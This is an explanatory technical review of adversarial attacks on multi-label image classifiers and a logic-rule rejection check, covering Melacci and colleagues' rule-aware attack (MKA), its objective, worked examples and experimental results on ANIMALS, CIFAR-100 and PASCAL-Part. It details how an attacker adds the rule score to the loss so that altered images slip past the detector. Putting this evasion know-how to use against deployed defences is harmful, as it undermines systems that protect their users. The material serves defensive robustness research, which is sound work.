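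The training loss depends only on the training images. Sotgiu explains that a classifier can therefore assign any class to regions containing few of these images with almost no effect on the loss. Sotgiu calls adversarial examples in these regions blind-spot evasion points.

In a multi-label classifier, each label has its own boundary. Near the training images, the region for "cat" lies inside the region for "animal", because the known labels and the rule penalty both train the classifier to predict "animal" whenever it predicts "cat". Where there are no training images, nothing keeps the two boundaries aligned. An attack that aims only to cross the "cat" boundary may therefore produce an image that the classifier labels "cat" but not "animal".

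Melacci and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a two-dimensional input space, using the four labels and four rules of the earlier motorbike example. It shows three careless attacks:

- **A motorbike becomes a cat.** The altered image enters the "cat" region outside the "animal" region, which breaks the rule that every cat is an animal.
- **An animal loses the label "animal".** The image lands where every label is off, which breaks the rule that at least one must be on. With outputs of 0.10 for "animal" and 0.05 for the other three labels, ϕ is 0.87, almost all of it from this rule.
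- **A fake cat is also a vehicle.** According to the paper, this breaks both the rule that every cat is an animal and the rule that no vehicle is an animal. If labels are simply on or off, it can break only one of them, depending on whether "animal" is on. With degrees of truth, it can partly break both.

Changing the "animal" score can't reduce the fake cat's total penalty. If "cat" and "vehicle" both score 0.9 and "animal" scores a, the two penalties are 0.9(1 − a) and 0.9a, which add up to 0.9 for every a. To reduce the total, the attacker has to lower the "vehicle" score or give up the "cat" prediction.

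In this drawing, the regions extend well beyond the training images. Melacci and colleagues consider this the most likely case, since common networks often make confident predictions far from their training data. They also draw an "ideal and extreme" case, in which each region fits tightly around its images. A small perturbation then rarely moves an image into another class's region but easily moves it into the unlabelled space between regions, where the prediction breaks the rule that at least one label must be on.

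A drawing can't show how often real attacks end up in such places. Sotgiu's experiments with detectors that measure distance from the training data suggest that this depends on the size of the perturbation. Slightly altered images landed far from the rest of the data, where the detectors caught them, but larger perturbations moved images into another class's region, where the detectors could not tell them from genuine members. A rule check probably has the same weakness, because an image well inside the "cat" region is likely to be inside the "animal" region too.

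### Pairing

The check fails if the classifier obeys the rules as well near the training data as on it. Melacci and colleagues call this condition pairing. Let L be the training images and H a set of points spread uniformly around the region where such images occur. The classifier is strongly paired when the average rule scores on the two sets are almost equal:

ζ = |ϕ(H) − ϕ(L)| ≈ 0.

Suppose the average is 0.20 on the training images. If it is 1.10 on the surrounding points, a threshold between the two values can separate many of those points from the training images. If it is 0.22, a threshold that rejects the surrounding points will usually reject ordinary images too. A large ζ does not guarantee safety, because it describes an average over random points and an attacker needs only one coherent point near the image.

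Apart from mutual exclusion, the rules for CIFAR-100 only connect parent classes with their children. Melacci and colleagues found that adversarial examples often activated a parent strongly together with one of its own children. This pairing probably arises because every rose in the training set is also a flower, so pixel changes that raise the score for "rose" also raise the score for "flowers". Some errors don't require the parent to change. If an attack turns a trout into a shark, "fish" stays active and is still correct.

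The rules for ANIMALS are harder to satisfy by accident because they link each species to a combination of attributes, such as a tawny coat, dark spots and a diet of meat. An attack on the species alone can leave the old attributes in place. The pairing of labels may also explain why the plain attack of Mahmood and Elhamifar often left the predictions coherent, since their labels formed a hierarchy like CIFAR-100's.

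The rejection check conflicts with research that tries to make networks obey rules more widely. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) argues that a logical constraint should hold both at an input and close to it. Flinkow and colleagues train networks this way by penalising the worst violation that a search finds near each training image. If this succeeds, fewer attacks produce contradictions, but the check also has less to detect, and the remaining wrong predictions obey the rules. If a classifier can only give outputs that obey the rules, the check has nothing to detect. Melacci and colleagues suggest that future work do the opposite and use adversarial training to strengthen rule violations away from real data.

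### Weights for blank predictions

A blank prediction, with every label off, breaks only the rules that require some label to be on, so the weights of these rules matter. Melacci and colleagues gave every rule a weight of 1 except the one that requires a main class, which they weighted at 10. (In ANIMALS and CIFAR-100 this is the mutual-exclusion rule, and in PASCAL-Part it is the rule that at least one kind of object must be present.)

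On PASCAL-Part, for example, a weight of 1 might not be enough to reject a blank prediction. Even after training with the rules, one network had an average score of 1.74 on clean test images, including the extra weight. A blank prediction would score at most 2 if all weights were 1, so it would not stand out from those images. With the larger weight, it scores at least 10.

The larger weight also penalises low confidence. If the classifier gives the correct main class 0.6 and all the others close to 0, the rule's penalty is about 0.4, which the weight raises to 4. The check therefore partly measures confidence, and it is likely to reject clean images that are difficult for the classifier.

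### Hidden auxiliary classes

Many applications need only one answer per image, such as the species of an animal. Melacci and colleagues adapt the check to this case by dividing the labels into two groups. The user sees only the main classes, which are mutually exclusive, so the system looks like an ordinary single-label classifier. The network also predicts auxiliary classes, such as "bird" or "long legs", which are used only to evaluate the rules.

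An attacker who doesn't know about the hidden labels will probably attack only the visible ones. In one example from the paper, an attack that ignores the rules changes the prediction from albatross to ostrich with an almost invisible perturbation, which also raises the rule score above the threshold. One of the rules for ANIMALS is that a bird that flies well is an albatross. If "bird" stays at 0.95 and "good flier" at 0.90 while "albatross" drops to 0.05, this rule alone adds 0.81 to the score.

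The variant is more demanding than the basic check because the network also has to learn auxiliary classes that the user didn't ask for. It doesn't suit PASCAL-Part, where one photograph can show several main objects. Hiding the labels also doesn't protect against a white-box attacker.

### Costs

The most direct drawback is that the check also refuses clean inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the check catches every attack. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also refuses about 100 clean inputs for each attack, so roughly 99% of its refusals are mistakes. When Melacci and colleagues counted refusals of clean images as errors, one network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 91.8% on ANIMALS and from 51.0% to 48.1% on CIFAR-100. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-100 probably because the network would have misclassified many of the refused images anyway.

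Someone also has to supply the rules. Melacci and colleagues argue that writing general rules takes experts less effort than labeling large batches of images, and they took the ANIMALS rules from a benchmark by the computer scientist P. H. Winston. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) considers rule-based detection flexible but lists the need for expert knowledge as a drawback. Rules can also describe a data set more accurately than they describe the world. Under the PASCAL-Part rules, anything with a hoof is a horse and anything with hair is a person, so a classifier that correctly identifies a cow and its hooves breaks a rule.

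Software can take over some of this work. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) uses a neural network to extract rules from clean data, then tests them in Melacci and colleagues' rejection check on photographs of 200 bird species. One learned rule identifies the black-footed albatross by its medium size, a bill that is neither all-purpose nor black, and wings without a multicoloured pattern. The learned rules significantly raised accuracy under an attack that ignored them. The more detailed rules protected the classifier better but took longer to evaluate.

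Language models can also translate written descriptions into formal rules. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the models' rules often resembled experts' formulas, although their quality depended on how detailed the descriptions were. They gave the models the labels and their meanings, so the models did not have to work out which concepts matter. They also distinguish rules that are too strict, which exclude valid outputs, from rules that are too permissive, which admit invalid ones. In a rejection check, an overly strict rule would cause false alarms, and an overly permissive one would let contradictions through.

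The threshold's reliability depends on the validation images. If they are easier than the ones the system receives in use, it will reject more than 10% of clean inputs. If clean images score high, τ has to be high too, and an attack can then break a rule outright while its score stays below τ. This is part of the problem on CIFAR-100, where Melacci and colleagues report higher scores on unaltered images and a higher threshold than on ANIMALS. They suggest giving each rule its own threshold, with lower values for more important rules, so that small violations of many rules can't hide a serious violation of one. They and Sotgiu also plan a model that learns from the individual penalties when to reject.

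## Adding the rule score to the attack

An attacker who knows about the rejection check has to make the classifier wrong while keeping the rule score ϕ at or below the threshold τ. The multi-label knowledge-driven adversarial attack (MKA) of Melacci and colleagues searches for the altered image that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the attack still is from changing the labels, and the second is ϕ multiplied by a weight.

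### Lowering one label and raising another

Every photograph has some labels that truly apply to it and others that don't. MKA works on one label of each kind at a time: p, the true label with the lowest output, and n, the false label with the highest. These are the labels about which the classifier is least sure, so they should be the easiest to flip. The attack minimises

max(l_p, −κ) − min(l_n, κ),

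where l_p and l_n are the logits of the two labels on the altered image, and κ is a cap that is zero or more. Without the cap, the formula would be l_p − l_n, and the attack could keep improving it forever by making the classifier more and more confident in the wrong answer. With κ = 2, it gains nothing by pushing the true label's logit below −2 (an output of about 0.12) or the false label's above 2 (about 0.88). The lowest possible value is therefore −2κ, or −4.

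When a label reaches its cap, the attack moves on to the next label of the same kind. Melacci and colleagues found that this worked better than attacking all the labels at once.

In the earlier motorbike example, the attack starts with "motorbike" (0.95) and "animal" (0.03), whose logits are about 2.9 and −3.5, so the formula's value starts at 6.4. Once "motorbike" has fallen to 0.12 and "animal" has risen to 0.88, the attack moves on to "vehicle" and "cat". If it has enough iterations and a large enough perturbation bound to finish, it reverses all four labels, and ϕ ends at 0.33. If it gets only halfway, the classifier predicts an animal that is also a vehicle, and ϕ is 0.86. The attack ignores this difference because the formula doesn't include the rules.

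The formula uses logits because the sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1. At an output of 0.99, a small change in the logit changes the output by only about a hundredth as much. A gradient computed from the output would therefore be tiny where the classifier is most confident. Because the formula uses the logit directly, the gradient with respect to the logit is 1 until the logit reaches the cap.

Unlike the attack of Song and colleagues, MKA needs no list of labels to change, because it picks them during the attack. This is convenient for testing a defence on thousands of images but less useful to a spammer who needs one particular label to disappear, although Melacci and colleagues note that an attacker can limit the search to a chosen subset of labels. The choice of labels is also only a heuristic, since a label with an output near 0.5 may need a larger change to the pixels than one with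 a more extreme output.

If an image has only one true label, the formula becomes a familiar single-label attack, which narrows and then reverses the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Melacci and colleagues mostly used this form, because they attacked only the main classes and each image in ANIMALS and CIFAR-100 has exactly one main class. For these images, p never changes.

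### The full objective

Adding the rule score gives the complete attack:

x⁎ = arg min over x′ of [max(l_p(x′), −κ) − min(l_n(x′), κ) + α · ϕ(x′)], subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

As in the standard attack, x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ε the perturbation bound, here on the L2 norm. The score ϕ is the one that the rejection check computes. The rule weight α sets how much a broken rule counts against progress on the labels. (Sotgiu writes the same objective with ρ in place of α.)

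Melacci and colleagues minimise it with 50 iterations of projected gradient descent. Besides the usual step and projection, each iteration computes the classifier's outputs for all labels, including the auxiliary classes that ϕ needs, and replaces p or n if it has reached its cap.

For rule sets so large that computing ϕ takes too long, Melacci and colleagues suggest using only some of the rules that mention each class, or drawing a random sample of rules at every iteration. They didn't need either in their experiments.

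When the attack works only on the main classes, the logit terms contain no auxiliary class, so any change in "bird" or "long legs" is either a side effect of the pixel changes or a result of α · ϕ.

Setting α to 0 removes the rules from the objective and leaves the plain multi-label attack. Melacci and colleagues use this as their black-box version, because an attacker who doesn't know about the check has no reason to include ϕ. Their black-box attacker also lacks the real network's weights and attacks a substitute with the same architecture, trained on a different split of the data. Because the two versions differ in more than knowledge of the rules, isolating the effect of the rule term would require running the attack on the real network both with α at 0 and with α above 0.

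### From albatross to ostrich

Take the earlier attack that turns an albatross into an "ostrich" but leaves the attributes alone. The rule that a bird that flies well is an albatross then has the penalty

P = bird × good flier × (1 − albatross) = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81.

If "good flier" drops to 0.10, the penalty falls to 0.09. The attack finds this change from the derivatives of P:

| Label | Derivative of P | Value | With respect to the logit | Effect of a step against the gradient |
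|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | good flier × (1 − albatross) | 0.86 | 0.041 | lowers "bird" |
| good flier | bird × (1 − albatross) | 0.90 | 0.081 | lowers "good flier" |
| albatross | −bird × good flier | −0.86 | −0.041 | raises "albatross" |

The fourth column multiplies each derivative by the slope of the sigmoid, which is the output times one minus the output. "Good flier" gets the largest value because it is the least certain of the three. If the classifier were 99% sure that the bird flies well, the value would be only about 0.009. MKA's logit terms avoid the flat ends of the sigmoid, but its rule term does not, so attributes the classifier is sure about are hard to change.

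Lowering "bird" would also satisfy this rule, but it would break another rule, that anything with feathers is a bird. If "feathers" is at 0.95, that other rule has a derivative of −0.95 for "bird", which slightly outweighs the 0.86 in the table, so the two rules together keep "bird" on. No comparable rule keeps "good flier" on, because the only other rule that mentions it requires only that at least one auxiliary class be present.

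The last row of the table works against the attack. The albatross rule also holds if "albatross" comes back on, so its penalty pushes up the label that the attack has just removed. This hardly matters while the label is above its cap, because the logit term pushes it down with strength 1 and the rule term, with α = 0.1, pushes it up with strength 0.004.

In the earlier "cat" example, the new label was the premise of a rule, so the penalty lowered that label's score. MKA adds the gradients of its terms, so their opposing parts cancel. Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack instead projects one gradient so that it no longer opposes the other.

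### Why the rule score rises before it falls

The albatross rule is one of 18, and the rule that exactly one species must be present is more influential, with an importance weight of 10. Its effect on "albatross" depends on the score for "ostrich". While "ostrich" is low, this rule pushes "albatross" up. Once "ostrich" is at 0.95 and "albatross" is at 0.05, the weighted derivative of this rule for "albatross" is about 9.4, so it pushes "albatross" down about eleven times as strongly as the albatross rule pushes it up. After the switch, the rule score as a whole helps the attack.

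Before the switch, the rule score hinders the attack. The next table shows an attack with κ = 2 and α = 0.1, using invented outputs. The score includes only the albatross rule and the one-species rule, with "bird" fixed at 0.95 and the other five species at 0.

| Stage | Albatross | Ostrich | Good flier | Logit terms | ϕ from the two rules | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
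| Halfway | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| Both labels at the cap | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.90 | −4.0 | 3.0 | −3.7 |
| After further iterations | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | −4.0 | 0.3 | −4.0 |

The objective falls at every stage, but ϕ rises to 6.1 before falling. The one-species rule alone adds at least 5.6 to ϕ wherever "albatross" and "ostrich" have equal outputs and the other species are at 0. A gradual change from one species to the other must therefore pass through a region the check would reject, although a large enough step could skip it.

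In the third row, both labels are at their caps, so the logit terms are flat and the only gradient left comes from α · ϕ. This gradient lowers "good flier" and raises the classifier's confidence in "ostrich". If a step raises "albatross" above 0.12 again, its logit term becomes active and pushes it back down. The cap thus keeps the wrong prediction in place while the rule term adjusts everything else. In this phase α affects only the size of the gradient, so its value hardly matters if the attack takes steps of fixed length.

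Melacci and colleagues report the same pattern in a real attack on one ANIMALS photograph with ε = 1, the largest bound they used on that collection. The prediction soon changes from albatross to ostrich while ϕ climbs above the rejection threshold. In later iterations ϕ falls below the threshold, and the final image passes the check. With α = 0, the prediction changes in the same way, but ϕ stays above the threshold. In both cases the change to the photograph is essentially invisible. They chose this image to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. They don't break ϕ down by rule, so the one-species rule is a likely but unconfirmed cause of the rise.

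The temporary rise doesn't harm a white-box attacker, who computes everything on a private copy of the system and submits only the final image. But the attacker shouldn't stop as soon as the prediction changes, as one might with an ordinary classifier, because the image would probably fail the check at that point.

MKA also keeps lowering ϕ after it has fallen below the threshold τ. An attacker who knows τ could replace ϕ with max(0, ϕ − τ), which is zero for every accepted image, and use the rest of the perturbation to make the wrong prediction more confident. But the image would then end up just under the threshold, and could be rejected if the real system differs slightly from the copy.

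### Two values of κ and a choice of α

The 2022 paper gives two values for the κ used in its experiments. The value is 2 where the paper introduces the objective, but infinite in the section on the experiments, to make the wrong predictions as confident as possible at each perturbation bound. The appendix suggests that κ was 2 for the white-box attacks and infinite for the black-box ones. Melacci and colleagues gave the same values in the same three places in 2020, and Sotgiu's thesis also contains both.

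The difference matters because an infinite κ would leave the rule term with very little influence. The logit terms would never go flat, and the attack would never move on from its first pair of labels. The importance weights for ANIMALS add up to 27, so with α = 0.1 the rule term can never exceed 2.7. An attack without a cap could break every rule completely and still improve its objective if this widened the gap between the two logits by more than 2.7. In the albatross example, the push on "good flier" would stay below a hundredth of the push on "albatross". If the white-box experiments had used an infinite κ, they would have tested a much weaker attack on the check than the formula suggests. The appendix is probably correct, because it is the most specific of the three passages and its setting is the only one that creates a phase in which the rule term acts alone.

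The appendix lists α as 0.1 for ANIMALS and 1 for PASCAL-Part, chosen to bring ϕ onto a scale comparable with the logits. It lists no value for CIFAR-100, which Melacci and colleagues added to the white-box tests after the 2020 version.

If α is too small, the attack may run out of iterations before repairing the broken rules, and if α is too large, the attack may never change the label. On the route in the table, where "ostrich" rises exactly as "albatross" falls, the one-species rule pushes back on each logit with a strength of up to about 1.1 × α, while the logit terms push forward with a strength of 1. At α = 0.1 the rule is too weak to stop the attack, but at α = 1 the attack could get stuck when "ostrich" reaches about 0.2. Using α = 1 is less risky on PASCAL-Part, where a photograph can show several objects. The corresponding rule only requires at least one object, so the attack can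 switch the new label on before it switches the old one off.

Melacci and colleagues tried several values of α and kept the one that gave the lowest value of the objective. This comparison is questionable because ϕ is never negative, so a smaller α lowers the objective even when the image stays the same. The attacker wants images that are both misclassified and accepted, so counting those images would be a better measure.

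### Coherent but still false

An attacked image can pass the check as an ostrich even if the classifier doesn't predict an ostrich's other attributes. The ANIMALS rule for ostriches lists attributes that are enough to make a bird an ostrich, but it doesn't require every ostrich to have them. If "ostrich" is at 0.95, the penalty can't exceed 0.05, whatever the classifier predicts about legs, neck or colour. The attack therefore doesn't need to raise "long legs" to keep the penalty low.

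The rule score doesn't lead the attack to remove "fly" from an ostrich prediction either, because "fly" and "good flier" are separate labels in ANIMALS and no rule connects them. A prediction of "ostrich", "bird", "feathers" and "fly" satisfies all 18 rules, although it describes an ostrich that can fly.

Predictions that fit an ostrich better can even get a higher penalty. Another rule is that a black-and-white bird that swims and doesn't fly is a penguin. Suppose the classifier gives the albatross photograph 0.90 for both "swims" and "black and white", 0.95 for "fly", and 0 for "penguin". The penalty of the penguin rule is then 0.04. If the attack lowered "fly" to 0.05, as would be right for an ostrich, the penalty would rise to 0.73.

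A defender could make the attack harder by adding rules in the other direction, such as "every ostrich has long legs". With "ostrich" at 0.95 and "long legs" at 0.05, this rule would add 0.90 to the score, and the attacker would have to change one more label within the same perturbation bound. But each added rule would have to be true of the photographs, and a picture showing only an ostrich's head would break this one if the labels record what is visible.

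### Comparison with a standard image attack

As Liu and colleagues point out, an attack on a single-label classifier usually has to consider only the label with the highest confidence. MKA has to deal with several, and some of them may be hidden from the user. Both kinds of attack limit the perturbation and follow a gradient, but they differ in most other ways:

| | Standard single-label attack | MKA with α > 0 |
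|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | The true class gives way to one wrong class | One or more true labels go off and false ones come on, along with any auxiliary classes that the rules connect to them |
| Objective | Raise the loss on the true class | Lower the capped logit terms plus α · ϕ |
| Knowledge needed | The network's weights, or a substitute network | Also the rules, their importance weights and the outputs for the auxiliary classes |
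| Success criterion | The predicted class is wrong | The prediction is wrong and ϕ is at most τ |

The threshold appears only in the success criterion, so an attacker who doesn't know it can still run MKA but can't tell in advance whether the image will pass.

### Reversing the sign

An attack can also use the same score to find contradictions. It drops the logit terms and maximises ϕ instead of minimising it, searching for an input near x on which the model breaks the rules as badly as possible, regardless of which labels are correct. Flinkow and colleagues use this kind of search in the training method described earlier.

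Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, applied the idea to natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The model gives each pair exactly one label, so inconsistencies can arise only between predictions on different pairs. For example, if one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. And if "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays with a ball", which in turn entails "The girl plays", then the first sentence must entail the last. A model that breaks such a rule has made at least one wrong prediction, and we can tell this without knowing the correct label of any pair.

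Their measure of a violation is

max(0, probability of the premise − probability of the conclusion),

which has the same form as the Łukasiewicz penalty. When a premise has two parts, they take the smaller of the two probabilities, as in Gödel logic. They could not follow a gradient through the pixels, because sentences consist of separate words. Their search instead makes small edits, such as replacing a word, deleting a phrase or inserting a phrase from another sentence, and looks for those that increase the violation. A language model filters out edits that produce implausible sentences. This filter has a role similar to that of the bound ε, but it doesn't preserve the meaning. The edited sentences can mean something new, which is acceptable here because the aim is to expose a contradiction and not to disguise one.

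Minervini and Riedel found that three neural networks often broke the rules even without an adversarial search, on the training sentences of SNLI, a standard collection for this task. When a network predicted that one sentence contradicted another, it failed to predict the reverse in 9.8%, 16.7% or 46.2% of cases, depending on the network. In 23.8% of cases, the weakest network also failed to predict that a sentence entails itself. Most of the rules' premises were the networks' own predictions, so these percentages measure inconsistency rather than the overall error rate.

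They then trained the networks further to reduce the violations that the search found. To test the networks, they picked the 100 pairs from the SNLI test set on which a given network was most inconsistent, added the same pairs in reverse order, and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. The accuracy of one network, DAM, rose from 47.4% to 83.3% on the set chosen with it, and from 86.3% to 86.4% on the ordinary SNLI test set. Accuracy also rose on sets chosen with a different network. For example, DAM went from 55.7% to 71.4% on the set chosen with ESIM, the most consistent of the three networks on the contradiction rule.

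## What the experiments on rule-aware attacks found

Melacci and colleagues (2021) ran MKA against networks with and without the rejection check on three small photograph collections, ANIMALS, CIFAR-100 and PASCAL-Part. MKA got past the check on many images, but so did an attack that doesn't use the rules, so it is hard to tell how much using the rules helped.

### Data and networks

ANIMALS contains about 8,300 photographs from ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels. Its rules include 120 implications between narrow and broad classes, and they make the classes on each level mutually exclusive. PASCAL-Part has about 10,100 photographs. Its rules include implications from each of the 44 parts to the objects that can have it, and from 16 of the 20 objects to their parts. Boats, tables, chairs and sofas have no listed parts, so an attack can add "sofa" to a prediction without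 adding any other label.

Melacci and colleagues kept labels on only 30% of the training images in PASCAL-Part and CIFAR-100, as in ANIMALS. On those images, they hid 70% of the labels in PASCAL-Part and none in CIFAR-100.

Every network started from ResNet50, a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet. Melacci and colleagues trained only a new last layer in the simpler version, and also adjusted the last convolutional layer in the fine-tuned version. They trained both versions with and without the rule score in the loss. The ANIMALS photographs also come from ImageNet, so ResNet50 may have been trained on many of them, which would help explain accuracies near 99%.

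Rule training slightly improved the fine-tuned network on clean images. Its accuracy on the main classes rose from 98.5% to 99.1% on ANIMALS and from 60.5% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100. PASCAL-Part photographs can show several objects, so the measure there was the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels. This score rose from 70.4% to 75.0%.

### How the scores treat refusals

Melacci and colleagues count a refusal as an error on clean images but as a correct answer under attack. A system that refused every input would therefore score 0% on clean images and 100% under any attack.

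This switch can make a network look better under attack than when it isn't attacked. When Melacci and colleagues computed an attack called Square on a substitute, it lowered the fine-tuned ANIMALS network's accuracy only from 98.6% to 98.2%. With the check in place, the score rose from 92.7% without the attack to 99.8% under it. Most of the attacked images had hardly changed, but refusing them now counted as correct. On CIFAR-100, the same switch raised the score from 57.4% to 66.2%.

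The scores under attack should therefore be compared with a baseline other than zero, because a check that refused 10% of all images at random would raise a score from 25% to 32.5% without detecting anything.

### Results for MKA

The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks on the main classes, in percent. The L2 norm of the perturbation is at most 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. Each accuracy under attack is an average over three trained networks, with two attacks on each.

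| | Clean images | White-box MKA | Black-box MKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ANIMALS** | | | |
| No defence | 98.6 | 25.6 | 51.2 |
| Rule training only | 99.1 | 31.7 | 76.7 |
| Rejection only | 92.7 | 39.3 | 88.9 |
| Rule training and rejection | 93.2 | 60.7 | 98.3 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| No defence | 59.4 | 29.0 | 48.4 |
| Rule training only | 60.0 | 31.4 | 51.6 |
| Rejection only | 57.4 | 31.1 | 55.1 |
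| Rule training and rejection | 56.7 | 37.6 | 60.2 |

On ANIMALS, the two defences together add 35 points against the white-box attack, compared with 6 for rule training alone and 14 for rejection alone. Rule training lowers the average rule score on clean test images from 0.38 to 0.09, which probably explains the larger gain, because the system can then use a stricter threshold without refusing more clean images. With both defences, the white-box attack still succeeds on 39% of the images.

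The gain from rejection is much less convincing on CIFAR-100. Refusing 10% of images at random would have raised 29.0% to about 36%, more than the 31.1% that the check achieved. With rule training, random refusal would have given about 38%, roughly the same as the check. A white-box attacker can lower an image's rule score to avoid refusal by the check, but can't influence a random refusal.

The bounds in these tests are very small. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.03 evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-100 image, each value moves by only 0.14 of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the image could erase much of the attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lets every colour value in an image from the CIFAR collections change by up to eight levels, which allows an L2 norm up to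 58 times as large.

Melacci and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the bound on perturbation size. On ANIMALS, the attacker needed a larger perturbation to do the same damage to a network trained on the rules than to one trained without them. On CIFAR-100, this held only for small bounds. They note that a white-box attack always evades the check if the bound is large enough. On PASCAL-Part, the check worked better on networks trained without the rules. They attribute this to small parts being hard to recognise, since falsely detected parts mislead the network when it trains on the rules.

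### Attacks that ignore the rules

Melacci and colleagues also tried the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test for single-label classifiers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) assembled AutoAttack from existing and new methods and ran it on more than 50 published models. For nearly all of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

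Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation bound. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps improved the objective or if the best result has stalled. APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy loss on the true class. Targeted APGD uses a different loss and tries several wrong classes in turn.

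The third attack, FAB-T, looks for the nearest image just beyond the boundary of a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and relies on the classifier's scores.

These attacks use only the main classes, not the rules. The next table shows the accuracy of ANIMALS networks with the check under these attacks and under white-box MKA, again at a bound of 0.5. The gradient-based attacks used the target network's weights.

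| Network with rejection | MKA | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 49.8 | 43.3 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Last layer only, rule training | 56.8 | 47.8 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Last layer only, stronger rule training | 57.5 | 45.8 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 39.3 | 36.8 | 90.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Fine-tuned, rule training | 60.7 | 66.6 | 97.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

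APGD-CE did more damage than MKA to four of the five networks, so an attacker doesn't need to know the rules to get past the check. The check did stop nearly all the images from the other attacks. On the first network in the table, targeted APGD caused a wrong prediction for 85% of the images, but only 3% also passed the check. For APGD-CE, the shares were 82% and 57%.

Melacci and colleagues attribute the success of APGD-CE to its finely tuned optimisation. They argue that it makes the classifier so confident in the wrong class that the predictions obey the rules as well as they do on ordinary images. They support this with a plot of each attacked image's classification loss and rule score, in which some APGD-CE images have a very high loss and a low rule score. No attack produced images with a moderate loss and a low rule score, which suggests that mildly wrong predictions are hard to keep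 consistent with the rules.

The rule that exactly one species must be present probably causes much of this pattern, since it raises the rule score for images where the classifier's outputs for two species are similar. FAB-T searches for such images, and the check caught nearly all of its successes. A simple threshold on the classifier's confidence might have caught many of them too.

Better optimisation can't be the whole explanation, because targeted APGD adjusts its steps in the same way. Its loss is different. For true class y and target class t, the targeted attack raises

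(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Suppose the true class has a logit of 2, the target has 4 and the next two classes have −4. The value is then 0.25. Doubling all the logits makes the classifier far more confident but leaves the value at 0.25. The cross-entropy loss rises from 2.1 to 4.0, so APGD-CE has a reason to keep increasing the classifier's confidence after the prediction is wrong.

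A confident wrong prediction isn't enough to evade the check either. Black-box MKA has no rule score and apparently no cap, so it optimises only the gap between two logits, which is close to the cross-entropy loss once the wrong class is well ahead. When Melacci and colleagues transferred both attacks from a substitute to the first network in the table, the check caught about 74% of the misclassified images from MKA but only 34% of those from APGD-CE. These comparisons suggest that APGD-CE succeeds because it combines a loss that rewards confidence with a strong optimiser, though the attacks also differ in other ways, such as the number of restarts.

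### The missing comparison for α

None of the reported experiments compares white-box MKA with and without the rule score on the same rejecting network, so none isolates the effect of the rule weight α. Melacci and colleagues also don't report how many images passed the check at each value of α they tried. The albatross photograph described earlier is their only direct illustration of what the rule score adds.

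CIFAR-100 offers some indirect evidence that the rule score helps. Without the check, APGD-CE did more damage than white-box MKA to four of the five networks. With the check, MKA did more damage to all five, by between 0.2 and 6.4 points:

| CIFAR-100 network | MKA, no check | APGD-CE, no check | MKA, with check | APGD-CE, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 21.9 | 22.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |
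| Last layer only, rule training | 27.4 | 24.6 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Last layer only, stronger rule training | 27.1 | 25.0 | 30.8 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 29.0 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuned, rule training | 31.4 | 29.6 | 37.6 | 37.8 |

This would be expected if the rule score helped MKA avoid rejection. On ANIMALS, however, adding the check did not consistently shift the balance towards MKA. The obvious next experiment is to combine the stronger optimiser with the rules by adding α · ϕ to the loss of APGD-CE. Melacci and colleagues report no such run, so the accuracies in these tables may be too high.

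The tables also list results for each attack separately. A defender would want to know the share of images on which every attack fails, because an attacker can try several methods and submit whichever image works. That share can't exceed the lowest figure in the table row, and it will be lower if other attacks succeed on images where the strongest one fails.

### Missing and wrong rules

People who write rules by hand will probably forget some. To test how much this matters, Melacci and colleagues removed the ANIMALS rules that mention "mammal", those that mention "bird", or both, and retrained the fine-tuned networks each time. Removing both groups leaves 4 of the 16 implications, and none of these concerns the albatross, the ostrich or the penguin.

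Against black-box MKA at a bound of 0.5, the check worked better with more rules, but it still helped with the smallest set. The rule that exactly one species must be present does not involve "mammal" or "bird", so it presumably remained in every set. If so, the smallest set's result is another sign that this rule accounts for much of the check's effect. Against white-box MKA, the number of rules made no consistent difference.

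A second experiment used faulty rules, in three versions:

- **Altered rules.** Four existing rules became false. One of them now implied that anything with feathers is a mammal.
- **Added rules.** Four false rules joined the original ones, such as "anything that flies is a mammal".
- **Loosened rules.** Four rules gained an alternative conclusion. For example, the description of a zebra now implied "zebra or tiger".

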